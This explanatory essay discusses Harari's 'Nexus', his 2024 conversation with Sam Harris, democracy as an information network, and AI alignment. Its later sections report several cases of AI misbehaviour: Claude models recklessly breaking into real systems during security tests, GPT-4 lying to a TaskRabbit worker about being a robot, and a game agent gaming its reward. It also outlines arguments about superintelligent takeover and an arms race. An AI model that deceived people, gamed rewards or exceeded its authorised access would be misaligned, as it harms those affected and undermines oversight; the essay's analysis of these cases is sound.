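# Sam Harris and Yuval Noah Harari on AI, "Nexus" and Democracy as an Information Network

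## The 2024 conversation and the book it was about

*Information & Social Order* (2024) is an episode of *Making Sense*, the podcast of the American writer Sam Harris. Harris talks with the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari about *Nexus*, Harari's history of information from the Stone Age to artificial intelligence (AI), published the month before. Harari compares societies by how information moves through them. In a democracy it flows along many independent channels, while totalitarian rulers try to draw it all into one hub. Harari thinks AI could damage democracies by entering public debate and taking over decisions that people used to make.

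Harris studied philosophy at Stanford and earned a doctorate in neuroscience at the University of California, Los Angeles. He became known for *The End of Faith*, an attack on religious belief, and later argued in *The Moral Landscape* that moral questions have true answers. Harris (2024) says on the podcast's page that he is interested in how a growing understanding of the world changes people's sense of how they should live, so a book about truth and what holds societies together is close to his usual subjects.

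Harari has a doctorate in history from Oxford and first specialised in the Middle Ages and warfare. He became famous with *Sapiens*, a one-volume history of humankind, and warned in *Homo Deus* (2016) that better information technology might take power away from people instead of giving them more. He is also a research fellow at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which researches threats to human survival. He writes about AI as a historian, though, and relies heavily on comparisons with older technologies.

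The two had spoken on the podcast at least four times before. Harris (2017), in *Reality and the Imagination*, asked Harari about the need for stories and a world without work. Harris (2018) asked him about threats to liberal democracy and the implications of AI, and Harris (2020) asked about the Covid-19 pandemic and distrust of institutions. Harris (2023), in *Gaza & Global Order*, asked about the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

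### What the episode covered

Harris released the conversation on 7 October 2024 as episode 386 in the series. The full recording lasts about two hours and is for subscribers. The free version lasts 47 minutes.

Harris names 26 topics in the published description. The list opens with humanity's capacity for self-destruction, which is also where Harari opens the book, and then moves to democracy and dictatorship as information networks. The next topic is the "naive view of information", Harari's name for the belief that more information leads to truth, and truth to wisdom and power. It is followed by the advantages of fiction over truth, trust in institutions, and self-correction, meaning a democracy's ability to find and repair its own errors. Harris then lists truth versus power and truth versus order, which both concern the possibility that a society can gain strength or cohesion from false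 beliefs. He follows these with "the suicide of conservatism", which refers to conservative parties turning against the institutions they used to protect. The last topics about information are how to fix social media, algorithms as editorial choices, and efficiency versus inefficiency.

The list then turns to politics. The American presidential election was four weeks away, and Harris names threats to democracy, the peaceful transfer of power and what he calls the authoritarian character of Trump's campaign for president. He also lists Israeli politics, Vladimir Putin and the war in Ukraine, why countries need patriotism and nationalism, and how vulnerable the world order is.

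The last part is mostly about Israel and religion. The conversation came out on the first anniversary of the Hamas attack, ten days after Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah. Harris lists Nasrallah's death, antisemitism and anti-colonialism, religious fanatics in Israel, the place of Arabs in Israeli society, Judaism in the Bible and after it, whether the region needed a wider war, and finally the danger of spirituality without ethics.

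By this count, 12 of the 26 topics belong to the book's theory of information and institutions, and 14 to current politics, war, Israel and religion. The count is a poor measure of how much time each topic got, and several of the political topics, such as the peaceful transfer of power, also bear on the book. Still, the conversation was not mainly about AI. If the list follows the order of the talk and the free version is its beginning, the public part is mostly about the theory of information and the subscribers' part mostly about politics and the Middle East.

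Harris's list of topics does not mention AI. The nearest entries are the two on social media and its algorithms. The list does end with "and other topics", and it would be strange if two people spent two hours on a book with AI in its subtitle and never brought it up. But nothing Harris has published about the episode shows that he and Harari debated alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, or an AI arms race, in which companies or states speed up development for fear that a rival will get ahead. Harari discusses both in *Nexus*, and the two men have each spoken about AI on other occasions, so those are better sources for their arguments.

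### The argument and structure of *Nexus*

Harari begins the book by asking why humans, who have gathered so much knowledge and power, are in his view close to ecological collapse and building machines that might escape their control. He recalls the Greek myth of Phaethon, who insists on driving the chariot of the sun, loses control of the horses and nearly burns the earth. He also recalls Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and does not know how to stop it. The usual moral of these stories is that pride and greed lead individuals to abuse power. Harari rejects it because he thinks no individual gains great power alone.

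Harari's own explanation is that human power comes from cooperation between large numbers of people, and that information holds these groups together. For most of history, much of that information has consisted of fictions and fantasies, which bind strangers even though each of them would usually like to know the truth. Large groups can therefore grow very powerful without growing wise, and individually decent people can do terrible things together. Harari's example is Germany in 1933. He notes that most Germans were not psychopaths, so he attributes their votes for Hitler to bad information rather than bad character.

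Harari's claim may excuse people too easily, since some supporters of cruel regimes knew what they were supporting and wanted it. His answer depends on a very broad use of the word "information", which includes myths, ideologies and religious stories as well as reports of fact. These shape what people want as well as what they believe, so on this reading his claim is plausible. It is also less surprising than it first sounds, since few historians would deny that ideology mattered in 1933. If bad information only means factual errors, the claim looks false. Harari does not hold that narrower version, since he accepts that scientists with accurate knowledge of a pathogen could turn it into a weapon if they believed in a racist ideology.

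Harari places his position between the naive view and what he calls the populist view, that information is only a weapon and people who claim to seek the truth are really seeking power. He finds the populist view among supporters of Donald Trump and of Jair Bolsonaro, the former president of Brazil, but also on the radical left, where he traces it back to Karl Marx. His main argument against it is that it undermines itself. If everyone who speaks of truth is lying to gain power, then so are the populists, and their listeners have no reason to believe them. He adds that people who distrust every institution and resolve to do their own research cannot, for instance, measure the earth's climate, because that takes records from all over the world and across centuries. The argument that populism undermines itself works only against the extreme version of the view. It doesn't rule out the milder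 view that experts often serve their own interests and should have to show their evidence, and Harari himself thinks that populists are right to distrust the naive view.

The book has eleven chapters in three parts. In the first, "Human Networks", Harari covers the time before computers. He first asks what information is, then discusses two means of organising large groups, mythology and bureaucracy. The Christian Church needed both. The stories of the Bible inspired believers, but the Bible would not exist if church officials had not selected, edited and distributed the texts. Harari thinks that the aims of storytellers and officials tend to conflict, and that rival churches struck different balances between them. In the next chapter, on error, he compares the Catholic Church with the scientific disciplines by how well each corrects its own mistakes. The part's last chapter is a short history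 of democracy and totalitarianism.

The second part, "The Inorganic Network", is about computers. Its three chapters cover how computers differ from printing presses, their constant operation, and their frequent errors. Harari's central claim here is that AI is an agent, able to make decisions and create new ideas by itself, whereas every earlier invention was a tool. Because he thinks a historian needs some distance from events, he draws his cases mostly from the 2010s, including the role of social media algorithms in the ethnic violence in Myanmar in 2016–17. That choice is defensible, but it means that much of the book's evidence about AI comes from systems that selected and spread what people had written, rather than from the chatbots and software agents that most readers now have in mind.

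In the third part, "Computer Politics", Harari asks how different societies might respond. He gives one chapter to democracies and whether their citizens can still hold a public conversation, one to totalitarian states, and one to the balance between countries. In his account, algorithms also pose a problem for dictators, who rule by frightening their subordinates, because it is not obvious how to frighten an algorithm. The 2025 paperback has a new afterword.

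Readers interested mainly in AI may be surprised by how late the book gets to it. In the paperback, the first part takes up about 190 of the roughly 390 pages of main text, the second about 110 and the third about 90. Harari defends this order by arguing that nobody can tell what is new about AI without knowing what printing presses and radios did. He also insists that history is not deterministic and that he is describing dangers people can still avoid. This is a sensible way to write about the future, but it makes the book hard to refute, since if a disaster doesn't happen, the reason may be that people heeded the warning. The claims that evidence can test are the ones about mechanisms, such as how algorithms affect the spread of falsehood or whether bots change anyone's mind.

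### Information networks, ranking algorithms and bots

Harari explains what he means by information with a story from the First World War. In October 1918, German forces had cut off an American battalion of more than five hundred men in northern France, and American gunners who had its position wrong were shelling it. The battalion's commander, Major Charles Whittlesey, wrote the position on a scrap of paper and sent it by carrier pigeon. The bird, Cher Ami, flew forty kilometres in about forty-five minutes despite being badly wounded, and the gunners corrected their aim. Harari acknowledges that some of the details are disputed. He uses the story to argue that any object can be information, depending on who uses it. The same scrap of paper was a matter of life or death to the soldiers, meant nothing to the pigeon and would have been food to termites.

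An information network consists of people, documents and machines, and the information that passes between them. The Roman Empire, the Catholic Church and the Soviet Union are all networks in this sense. In *Homo Deus* Harari also applied the idea to animals and markets, which take in data, make decisions and send data out again. The term is so broad that calling the United States an information network means only that Americans communicate. The idea becomes useful when Harari asks more specifically which way the information flows, who can block it, and whether anyone can notice a mistake. When a Soviet official sent a false harvest report to Moscow, few people outside the hierarchy could safely contradict it. If an American governor issued a false report, newspapers, courts and an opposition party could investigate without the governor's permission.

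For most of history, the machines and animals in such networks only carried messages. Cher Ami did not choose which messages to deliver, nor does a printing press choose which books to print. A ranking algorithm does something closer to choosing when it determines which posts a social media user sees and in what order. Some selection is necessary because a user may follow hundreds of accounts but read for only ten minutes. In a typical system, the program estimates how likely the user is to like, share or comment on each available post. It multiplies each estimate by a weight the company has set, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

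A made-up example shows how much a post's ranking depends on the weights. Suppose a company gives one point for a like and ten for a share. A calm post with a 40 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a share scores 0.4 plus 0.1, or 0.5. An angry post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 5 per cent chance of a share scores 0.1 plus 0.5, or 0.6, so the user sees it first despite being four times as likely to like the calm one. Nobody at the company picked the angry post, and perhaps nobody there even knows it exists, but somebody decided that a share was worth ten likes. Accuracy doesn't affect the score unless somebody decides to include it. This is a fair way to understand the entry "algorithms as editorial choices" on Harris's list. Companies often set the weights to maximise engagement (clicks, shares and time spent) because they earn their money from advertising, and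 users who spend more time on the site see more advertisements.

A bot is a software account that posts or converses. Simple bots repeat prepared messages or pass on other people's, and an attentive reader can often spot them. A bot that runs on a language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, can answer objections, keep up a personality for weeks and write something different to everyone it meets. Many bots, like the assistant on a bank's website, are open about what they are, but Harari worries about those that pass for human. Citizens in a democracy are supposed to learn each other's views from one another, and he asks how they can still do so when they cannot tell whether they are talking to a person.

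Bots produce posts, while ranking algorithms distribute posts, most of them written by people. The two are easy to confuse because both are software that affects what people read. Bots can also influence what the algorithm distributes. A thousand bots with no followers will reach almost no one by posting, but if they all like and share the same message, the algorithm may count this as public interest and show the message to real users, unless the company filters out the bots.

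## Truth, order and self-correction in a democracy

Harari's worries about bots and ranking algorithms depend on a more general argument, about why large groups of people come to believe false things and what a democracy can do about it. It has five steps:

1. Most information does not aim at truth.
2. Truth is costly to find, complicated and often painful, while fiction is cheap, simple and flattering.
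3. So fiction tends to win wherever nobody filters information.
4. So a society needs institutions that pay for truth and correct errors.
5. A democracy has such institutions and spreads information over many centres. A dictatorship lacks them and gathers information in one.

The opening claim comes from the first chapter of *Nexus*. Harari made the rest of the argument to Harris in 2024, according to Summify's *Yuval Noah Harari*, an automated summary of the episode.

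### Does more information bring truth?

Harari defines truth in the ordinary way, as an accurate representation of some part of reality. There is only one reality, however many opinions people hold about it, but no statement covers all of it. A spy who reports ten thousand Ottoman soldiers in Gaza may be right and still leave out how many of them are raw recruits.

Harari defines information much less conventionally, as whatever connects separate points into a network. A marching song is information because it gets soldiers to move together, and so is the DNA that helps a zebra's cells work as one body. It makes no sense to ask whether a song or a zebra's DNA is true. False statements connect people too. Some 600 million people watched the moon landing in 1969, and conspiracy theorists have since bonded over videos claiming that it never happened.

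Harari counts songs and DNA as information, so it is hardly surprising that most information does not aim at truth. His argument about democracy depends on a claim about what people assert. His better examples for that are astrology, which Roman emperors consulted before making decisions, and the Bible, which became hugely influential although genetics and archaeology contradict its account of human origins. But astrologers and the people who wrote Genesis may well have been trying to describe the world correctly. These cases show that a text can be influential without being accurate, which is probably all Harari needs.

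People who hold the naive view know that mistakes and lies exist, but they expect more information to expose them. They even expect it to cure racism, which they blame on ignorance of biology and history. The critic Steven Poole objects that almost nobody believes this. Harari does name some believers. Ronald Reagan predicted in 1989 that the microchip would bring down totalitarian control, and Barack Obama told an audience in Shanghai in 2009 that societies grow stronger as information flows more freely. But Reagan was talking about censorship, and neither man promised that information would make anyone wise. The futurist Ray Kurzweil comes closer, since he thinks information technology by its nature improves nearly every aspect of life. So did Bill Gates, who admits in his endorsement in the paperback that he was wrong to think more information was always good. Poole seems right that few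 people hold the view in full, but people with great influence over technology have held something like it.

Louis Brandeis is a stronger opponent for Harari. The Supreme Court justice wrote in 1927 that the remedy for false speech is more speech, provided there is enough time for discussion to expose the falsehood. Harari's argument works better as a reason to doubt that there is enough time than as a refutation of people who think all information is good.

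He also accepts that more information has often helped. Of twelve children in Goethe's family over two generations, including the poet himself, only three reached adulthood. By 2020 more than 95 per cent of children worldwide lived past fifteen, which Harari credits to the collection and sharing of medical data. Poole makes a similar point about printing, which he considers essential to science. Harari stresses the harm, and a digest of reviews in The Week cites his example of the printing press spreading fears about witchcraft. The two claims are compatible, since printers gave astronomers in different cities identical tables to compare and also sold manuals for hunting witches. Somebody still had to work out which books were right.

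The history of printing also raises a problem for Harari's remedy. The Catholic Church was the most powerful filter on information in early modern Europe, and in 1616 it banned Copernicus's book on the motion of the earth pending corrections. A society that wants institutions to hold back falsehood has to worry that they may also suppress true ideas.

### What truth costs

Harari told the British podcast The News Agents that truth is rare because it takes research, checking, time and money, whereas lies take little time or money. A historian may spend years studying why an empire fell, while a propagandist can make up a reason in an afternoon. The propagandist can also simplify the story to suit the audience and leave out whatever would hurt their pride. According to Summify, Harari gave Harris the example of a politician who loses votes by telling the whole truth about the Israeli–Palestinian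 conflict.

This claim about costs seems right, but it does not follow that fiction wins. People pay for accurate weather forecasts and share prices because mistakes cost them money. A farmer who trusts an overly optimistic forecast may lose the crop, while a voter who trusts a flattering story about the nation's past loses almost nothing, because a single vote hardly ever decides an election. Fiction should therefore do best in politics, religion and national history, and worst where errors quickly hurt the person who makes them. This claim is weaker than Harari's, but it covers the subjects that matter most to a democracy.

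If individual voters have little reason to work out what is true in politics, somebody else has to. Newspapers, universities and courts employ people to check things before anyone asks, and can punish those who get them wrong. Harari adds that these institutions must also look for their own errors. Appeal courts and peer review exist because judges and scientists make mistakes. He calls these self-correcting mechanisms, and they matter more in his theory than the filtering, since without them a filter could preserve the mistakes of whoever runs it.

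### Why elections are not enough

An election is the best-known self-correcting mechanism, since it lets voters remove a government that has failed. Its weakness is that the government usually runs it. According to Summify's account of the talk, Harari gave the example of Venezuela, where he said Nicolás Maduro had rigged the vote. After the presidential election of July 2024, the opposition published printed tallies from over 80 per cent of the voting machines, which showed its candidate winning by about two to one. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner anyway, and the supreme court upheld the result, though an independent court might have acted on the tallies.

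Harari is right that elections depend on other institutions, but Venezuela is a difficult case for a theory that explains politics by the flow of information. Anyone with an internet connection could read the tallies, but the opposition lacked soldiers and judges. Correcting an error requires people with the power to act on what they know. An election also records what voters want, and a majority can be wrong about a fact, such as whether a vaccine works.

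Dennis Duncan, who reviewed the book for The New York Times, finds Harari's contrast between democracies and dictatorships too vague, and too open to counterexample, to make a useful theory of information. The blogger Tony reprinted the whole review in *New Book* and told readers they could begin at Part II, where the book turns to computers. Duncan's two complaints fit different parts of the theory. The definition of information is vague, because almost anything can connect people. Harari's claim about democracies is specific enough to have counterexamples, since it implies that they should find and fix disastrous mistakes sooner than dictatorships do.

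There is some good evidence that democracies correct their errors. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials reported inflated harvests to please their superiors, the government took grain based on those figures, and tens of millions of people starved. Sen's observation doesn't show that democracies are good at correcting slower or less visible errors, such as gradual soil loss or growing public debt.

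Harari also combines two features of democracy that can exist separately, many centres and self-correction. Having many centres helps only if some of them check what the others say. Europe during the witch hunts had many rulers, several churches and hundreds of printers, and no single hub controlled them, yet Harari himself blames the hunts on weak self-correction.

Several reviewers also doubt the history. Duncan complains that the first half jumps from Assyrian clay tablets to a cholera outbreak to the Peasants' Revolt, and seems neither controlled nor especially expert. Immerwahr (2024), in *Yuval Noah Harari’s Apocalyptic Vision*, compares Harari to Silicon Valley's ideal chatbot because he "boils all of history down to bullet points". In extracts published in The Week, Michael Marshall of New Scientist praises the comparison of democracies with dictatorships but finds banalities among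 the insights. The Economist, also quoted there, calls Harari's view of information strikingly original but warns that the leaps across millennia may disorient some readers.

Harari's reliance on a few examples is a more serious problem than his wide range, which isn't a fault in itself. He openly says that he chose the examples himself. They can illustrate an idea, but they can't show how often it holds. To judge that, a reader would also need to see the democracies that persisted in an error and the dictatorships that corrected one.

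### Truth, order and the atom bomb

Harari thinks large societies need order as well as truth. He uses "order" to mean the ability of huge numbers of people to cooperate under common rules. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he points out that perhaps a hundred chimpanzees can cooperate, while humans cooperate in the billions. He thinks fictions make much of that cooperation possible.

Harari gave Harris the example of a state that wants an atom bomb. It has to get the physics right, or the bomb will not explode. But a government can't persuade millions of people to mine uranium, build factories and pay taxes by showing them Einstein's equation. Harari says it needs an ideology or a religion for that, and that people who are good at ideology tend to give orders to those who are good at physics.

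The example shows that building a bomb takes a shared purpose as well as knowledge, but not that the purpose must rest on anything false. The Manhattan Project employed more than a hundred thousand people, most of whom did not know what they were making. They worked for wages and to help win a war, and many of the leading physicists joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. That fear turned out to be exaggerated, but it was reasonable given the evidence they had.

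The Soviet bomb supports Harari better. In 1948 Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and Soviet biologists lost their posts for disagreeing. Physicists kept much more freedom, and they tested a bomb the next year. Stalin could allow truth where he needed it and forbid it elsewhere, which badly damaged Soviet biology but didn't remove him from power. This is evidence against expecting regimes built on delusion to collapse by themselves. Harari makes the same point about the Second World War, noting that the Axis powers came within reach of victory in late 1941 and early 1942.

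Truth and order can therefore conflict. Harari accepts that strong self-correcting mechanisms can destabilise an institution, because its members keep finding reasons to doubt it. He suggests that the Catholic Church may have lasted so long partly because its mechanisms were weak. In the talk he also defended some of democracy's inefficiency as protection against totalitarian rule, and said that citizens have to keep debating how much surveillance or immigration to allow. This is sensible, but it gives little help with a particular decision, since "the right balance" can describe almost any policy.

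### Is money a fiction?

Harari counts money, nations and constitutions among the shared fictions that create order. In their 2017 conversation, Harris objected to the word "fiction" because nobody has to be deceived to use money or respect rights. The objection is a good one. Someone who accepts a ten-pound note expects shops to accept it in turn, and that expectation is true because enough other people share it. The belief that God gave Moses the law, by contrast, is true or false regardless of how many people hold it.

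Harari usually answers that a fiction, in his sense, is not a lie. He had already distinguished lying in *Sapiens* from what he calls an imagined reality, which has real effects as long as people share a belief in it. This distinction answers the charge of deceit, but it still groups banknotes with religious revelations, and a reader could easily conclude that all cooperation depends on error.

In the 2024 talk, according to Summify, Harari calls fictions such as money and constitutions valuable conventions and says that people should admit having made them. This is very close to the distinction Harris wanted, so their remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "fiction". The word is still a problem in *Nexus* because a constitution is not a delusion, yet Harari says in the prologue that people built large networks on "fictions, fantasies and mass delusions".

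Harari's contrast between the US Constitution and the Ten Commandments shows why the admission matters. The Constitution begins with "We the People", so it claims only human authority, and it includes a procedure for changing it. Two thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, and three quarters of the states must then approve it. The Ten Commandments present themselves as the words of God. Both texts originally accepted slavery. The Constitution required the return of people who had escaped from it, and the last commandment forbids coveting a neighbour's slaves along with his house and his ox. Americans abolished slavery by amendment in 1865, but the commandment still mentions slaves because the Ten Commandments contain no procedure for changing them.

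The comparison is somewhat too generous to the Constitution. The amendment passed at the end of a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people, and Congress could pass it because most of the slave states had left. Jews and Christians came to reject slavery by reinterpreting their scriptures, without changing the text. So a written procedure is neither sufficient for correction nor always necessary. It does give reformers a lawful way to say that the founders were wrong, whereas believers usually have to argue that God never approved of the practice they reject.

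### Who is damaging trust?

Harari also told The News Agents that democracy is built on trust, which requires truth, and dictatorship on terror. He thinks that if citizens trust no common source, only fear can hold them together, so people who attack universities, courts and newspapers help would-be dictators even when they claim to be fighting an elite. This contrast between trust and terror is too simple. Many Germans trusted Hitler, and Harari himself describes Nazi Germany as a network that drew strength from deluded ideas.

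Critics also get too much of the blame in this argument, since institutions lose trust through their own failures. Two such failures gave citizens evidence for trusting institutions less. In 2003 the American and British governments went to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist, and much of the press repeated their claims. In 2015 a large group of psychologists reran 100 published experiments and got a statistically significant result in only 36 per cent of them, compared with 97 per cent of the originals.

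Harari can reply that journalists exposed the first failure and psychologists the second, which is how self-correction should work. That is fair, but it shows how hard it is to keep both truth and trust, because an institution that admits its errors gives people more reasons to doubt it than one that hides them, at least until those errors are discovered. In the talk, Harris and Harari also discussed the charge that American universities are politically biased. This is a harder case for Harari, because scholars who share an outlook may miss errors that suit it, and peer reviewers who share it won't catch them.

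Harari said that formerly conservative parties have turned revolutionary, and he named Donald Trump and Elon Musk as figures who distrust institutions. Harris considered Trump's candidacy authoritarian.

In his 2017 inaugural address, Trump said that a small group in Washington had prospered while the people paid. Many of his supporters think that officials, professors and journalists had already turned supposedly neutral institutions against them, and that a president who dismisses unelected officials is giving power back to voters. They also say that Democrats themselves damaged democracy by prosecuting Trump and by replacing Joe Biden as their 2024 candidate without new primaries.

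Harari's theory suggests asking whether courts, reporters and the next government could still discover a mistake and undo it, though the theory doesn't determine which institutions deserve to survive. A president who replaces officials may pass that test, since a successor can replace them again. Trump's refusal to accept defeat in 2020, after judges had rejected dozens of lawsuits from his side, is much harder to defend by that test, because it was an attempt to stop voters from correcting what they saw as their own mistake.

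## AI as an agent, alignment and the arms race

Courts, newspapers and elections exist to correct decisions that people make. When Harari calls AI an agent, he means that machines now make some decisions and produce some new ideas by themselves. He had this idea slightly before he started using the word "agent". *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reported that he was still calling AI the first tool able to decide by itself.

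### Which machines pass the test?

Older inventions were not agents. Harari points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a commentary on it or compose a new holy book. An atom bomb is not an agent either, since people choose which city to drop it on.

A ranking algorithm is harder to classify. In a conversation that the Center for Humane Technology recorded four days before Harris released his episode, Harari counted social media algorithms as AIs, though very primitive ones, because they had discovered by trial and error on millions of users that outrage was the best way to increase engagement. They pass the first half of the test in one narrow field, but they barely meet the second because they only chose among posts that people had written.

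A thermostat decides when to turn on the heating only in a loose sense, because an engineer can predict what it will do from its settings. The ranking algorithm learned a method its makers had not planned, and Harari allows for this difference when he adds that an AI can learn and change by itself.

The AI agents of 2026 pass much more clearly. Such an agent is a language model connected to other software. A user gives it a goal, and it chooses a step, such as running a program or opening a website, reads the result and chooses the next step. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic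 concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. No one at Anthropic had decided to break into those systems, but people had set the tasks and made the mistake that connected the models to the internet.

Electe's newsletter article *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong* objects that calling AI an agent absolves the people who really decide, such as managers who choose a goal because it makes money. A company could try to use the word that way. But people already hold one another responsible for what agents do. A dog's owner answers for its bite, and an employer can be liable for what an employee does at work. Calling AI an agent adds a warning that its owner's good intentions are not enough.

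An agent doesn't have to be conscious either. In *Nexus*, Harari separates intelligence, the ability to attain goals, from consciousness, the ability to feel things such as pain or love. Bacteria can find food, for example, but as far as anyone knows they don't feel hungry. So a reader who is certain that computers feel nothing can still accept Harari's claims about their decisions.

### Can a machine have a new idea?

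Harari's best-known example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. He told El País in July 2026 that it won by inventing a new way to play. Some commentators took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake, and the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. Professionals have since learned from such programs, so the new approach was also useful. But unlike politics, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaGo could practise it against itself millions of times.

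Harari's other example is weaker. In his telling, researchers asked GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. GPT-4 could not solve it, so it contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. Harari stresses that nobody had told GPT-4 to lie.

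OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes this exchange and supports Harari's account of the lie. It also says that the model, "when prompted to reason out loud", reasoned that it should not reveal it was a robot, so a researcher was guiding it at that point. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who read the testers' fuller account, pointed out that a person had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model. The report adds that the testers found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources without help. GPT-4 came up with the lie, but people supplied much of the plan. Anthropic's incidents would support Harari's point better.

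Steven Poole went further and wrote in 2024 that no chatbot had created new ideas. That claim is now out of date. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction completely new. People posed both problems, but the solutions can still count as new ideas, just as a student who proves her teacher's conjecture has surely had an idea.

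Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and colleagues (2025) offer a subtler objection in a *Science* article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They think a large model resembles writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people know. This is close to Harari's view of history, but they deny that the models are intelligent agents.

Their comparison also exposes a gap in Harari's test. A market sets prices that no trader chose, and a bureaucracy can reach a ruling that no single official wanted. If those are decisions, AI is not the first invention to make them. Harari could answer that markets and bureaucracies consist of people, any of whom might refuse an order or talk to a newspaper, and this seems to be the important difference. The new proofs also count against the view that models only reorganise existing knowledge, unless reorganising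 includes most of what mathematicians do. A model trained entirely on human culture can still act in ways that nobody planned.

### The boat race and the problem of goals

A badly chosen goal becomes dangerous when a machine chooses its own methods. Harari introduces alignment with a 2016 OpenAI experiment on CoastRunners, a speedboat-racing video game. The researchers wanted their program to win races but rewarded it for the game's points, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, hitting other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but OpenAI reported that its score was on average about 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

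Harari compares the alignment problem to winning a war without achieving its purpose. He takes the idea from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who held that military action makes sense only if it serves a political aim. Napoleon's victories eliminated many of Germany's small states, which helped lead to a united Germany that later defeated France. American forces won the major battles after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but their government did not get the stable ally it wanted. A powerful computer might likewise succeed at every task and leave its makers worse off.

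The comparison conflates two different mistakes. OpenAI's researchers knew what they wanted but rewarded something else. The other mistake is made by a government that invades a country with no clear idea of what it wants to follow. Better measurement helps with the first mistake but does little for the second.

Harari thinks the second is more fundamental, because no ethical theory supplies a final goal that would be safe to give a machine. Immanuel Kant proposed that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Harari objects that a Nazi could accept a rule against murdering human beings and then claim that Jews were not human. A computer, which is not itself human, might draw the boundary somewhere else. Utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham want to reduce suffering and increase happiness. But nobody has a unit for measuring suffering, and the promise of enough happiness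 later can seem to justify almost any cruelty now.

Philosophers have heard these objections before. A Kantian would blame the Nazi's false and hateful belief about who is human, not the rule. That is a good answer in ethics, but it doesn't help an engineer much because a machine could have false beliefs too.

Harari's assumption that a machine needs one final goal is more doubtful. Instead of giving chatbots a single goal, companies usually train them on examples of good and bad answers, and sometimes on written principles that include accepting correction. Harari himself wants engineers to teach computers to doubt themselves, which extends his idea of self-correcting mechanisms to machines. In Anthropic's incidents, the models carried on despite having reasons for doubt, which suggests that this training is still unreliable.

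### Harris's argument about superintelligence

Harris made his own case eight years before the episode on *Nexus*. Harris (2016), in the TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, argued from three premises:

1. Intelligence is a matter of processing information in physical systems.
2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. Human beings are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence.

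If all three are true, people will eventually build machines far more intelligent than themselves, unless some catastrophe stops progress first. The rate of progress affects only the date. The first premise need only mean that machines can do what intelligent people do, whether or not the machines experience anything. The mathematics of 2026 has made this much harder to doubt.

The premises do not show that people would lose control. Harris filled that gap with an analogy about ants. People do not hate ants, but they will destroy a nest without much thought if it is where they want to build. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), a record of a public conversation in London, Harari uses chickens instead. He says there is no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, and that chickens don't control humans.

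That conclusion is hasty, and Harari himself gives a counterexample. In his account of the atom bomb, brilliant physicists take orders from people who are good at ideology. He could reply that physicists and ideologues are the same species, so the gap between them is small, and that the ideologues have soldiers. But then it matters a lot who commands the soldiers and the money, and people can still decide how much of either to put under a machine's control.

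Harris returned to the subject in *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), a podcast episode with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The two had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which explains why a machine might end up with the wrong goals even if its makers chose the right ones. Engineers adjust a modern AI until it behaves well in training rather than writing its goals line by line, so its aims may match theirs only in the situations they tried. Similarly, humans evolved a taste for sweet food because sugar provides energy, then invented sweeteners that provide almost none.

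Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should forbid building one. They give good reason to expect some mismatch in goals, but it is less clear why the mismatch must be fatal, since engineers can study weaker systems first and correct the problems they find. They answer that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over, and that if a superintelligence failed, nobody would be left to correct it. If they are right, this is the one kind of error that Harari's self-correcting mechanisms could not fix.

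### Why rivals race

In his TED talk Harris also explained why such a machine would cause an AI arms race. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he said, so a machine only as clever as a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT could do a million years of their work in one year. A rival six months behind would be 500,000 years of work behind. Harris asked what Russia or China would do if they heard that an American company was about to switch on such a machine. He thought even a rumour might make people go berserk.

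The multiplication is correct, but it counts only time spent thinking. Suppose a tenth of the time in a research project is spent waiting for cells to grow or factories to deliver parts. A machine that did all the thinking instantly would finish in a tenth of the time, so a six-month lead would equal about five years of research at the human pace. The lead could be much larger in mathematics and software, where there is less waiting. Five years would still be enough to alarm generals, so there is reason to expect a race even if the original figure is wrong.

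In a talk recorded by the Center for Humane Technology, Harari said that after an hour or two of discussion, most leaders of AI companies admit to him that they would like to slow down but say they cannot trust their competitors. When he asks how they will trust the new intelligences they are building, they say they expect to figure that out. He calls this the key paradox of the AI revolution.

It isn't quite a contradiction, because a company can inspect and retrain its own model but not a competitor's. Still, this reply works only if the company learns to control a superintelligence in time, and racing leaves it less time.

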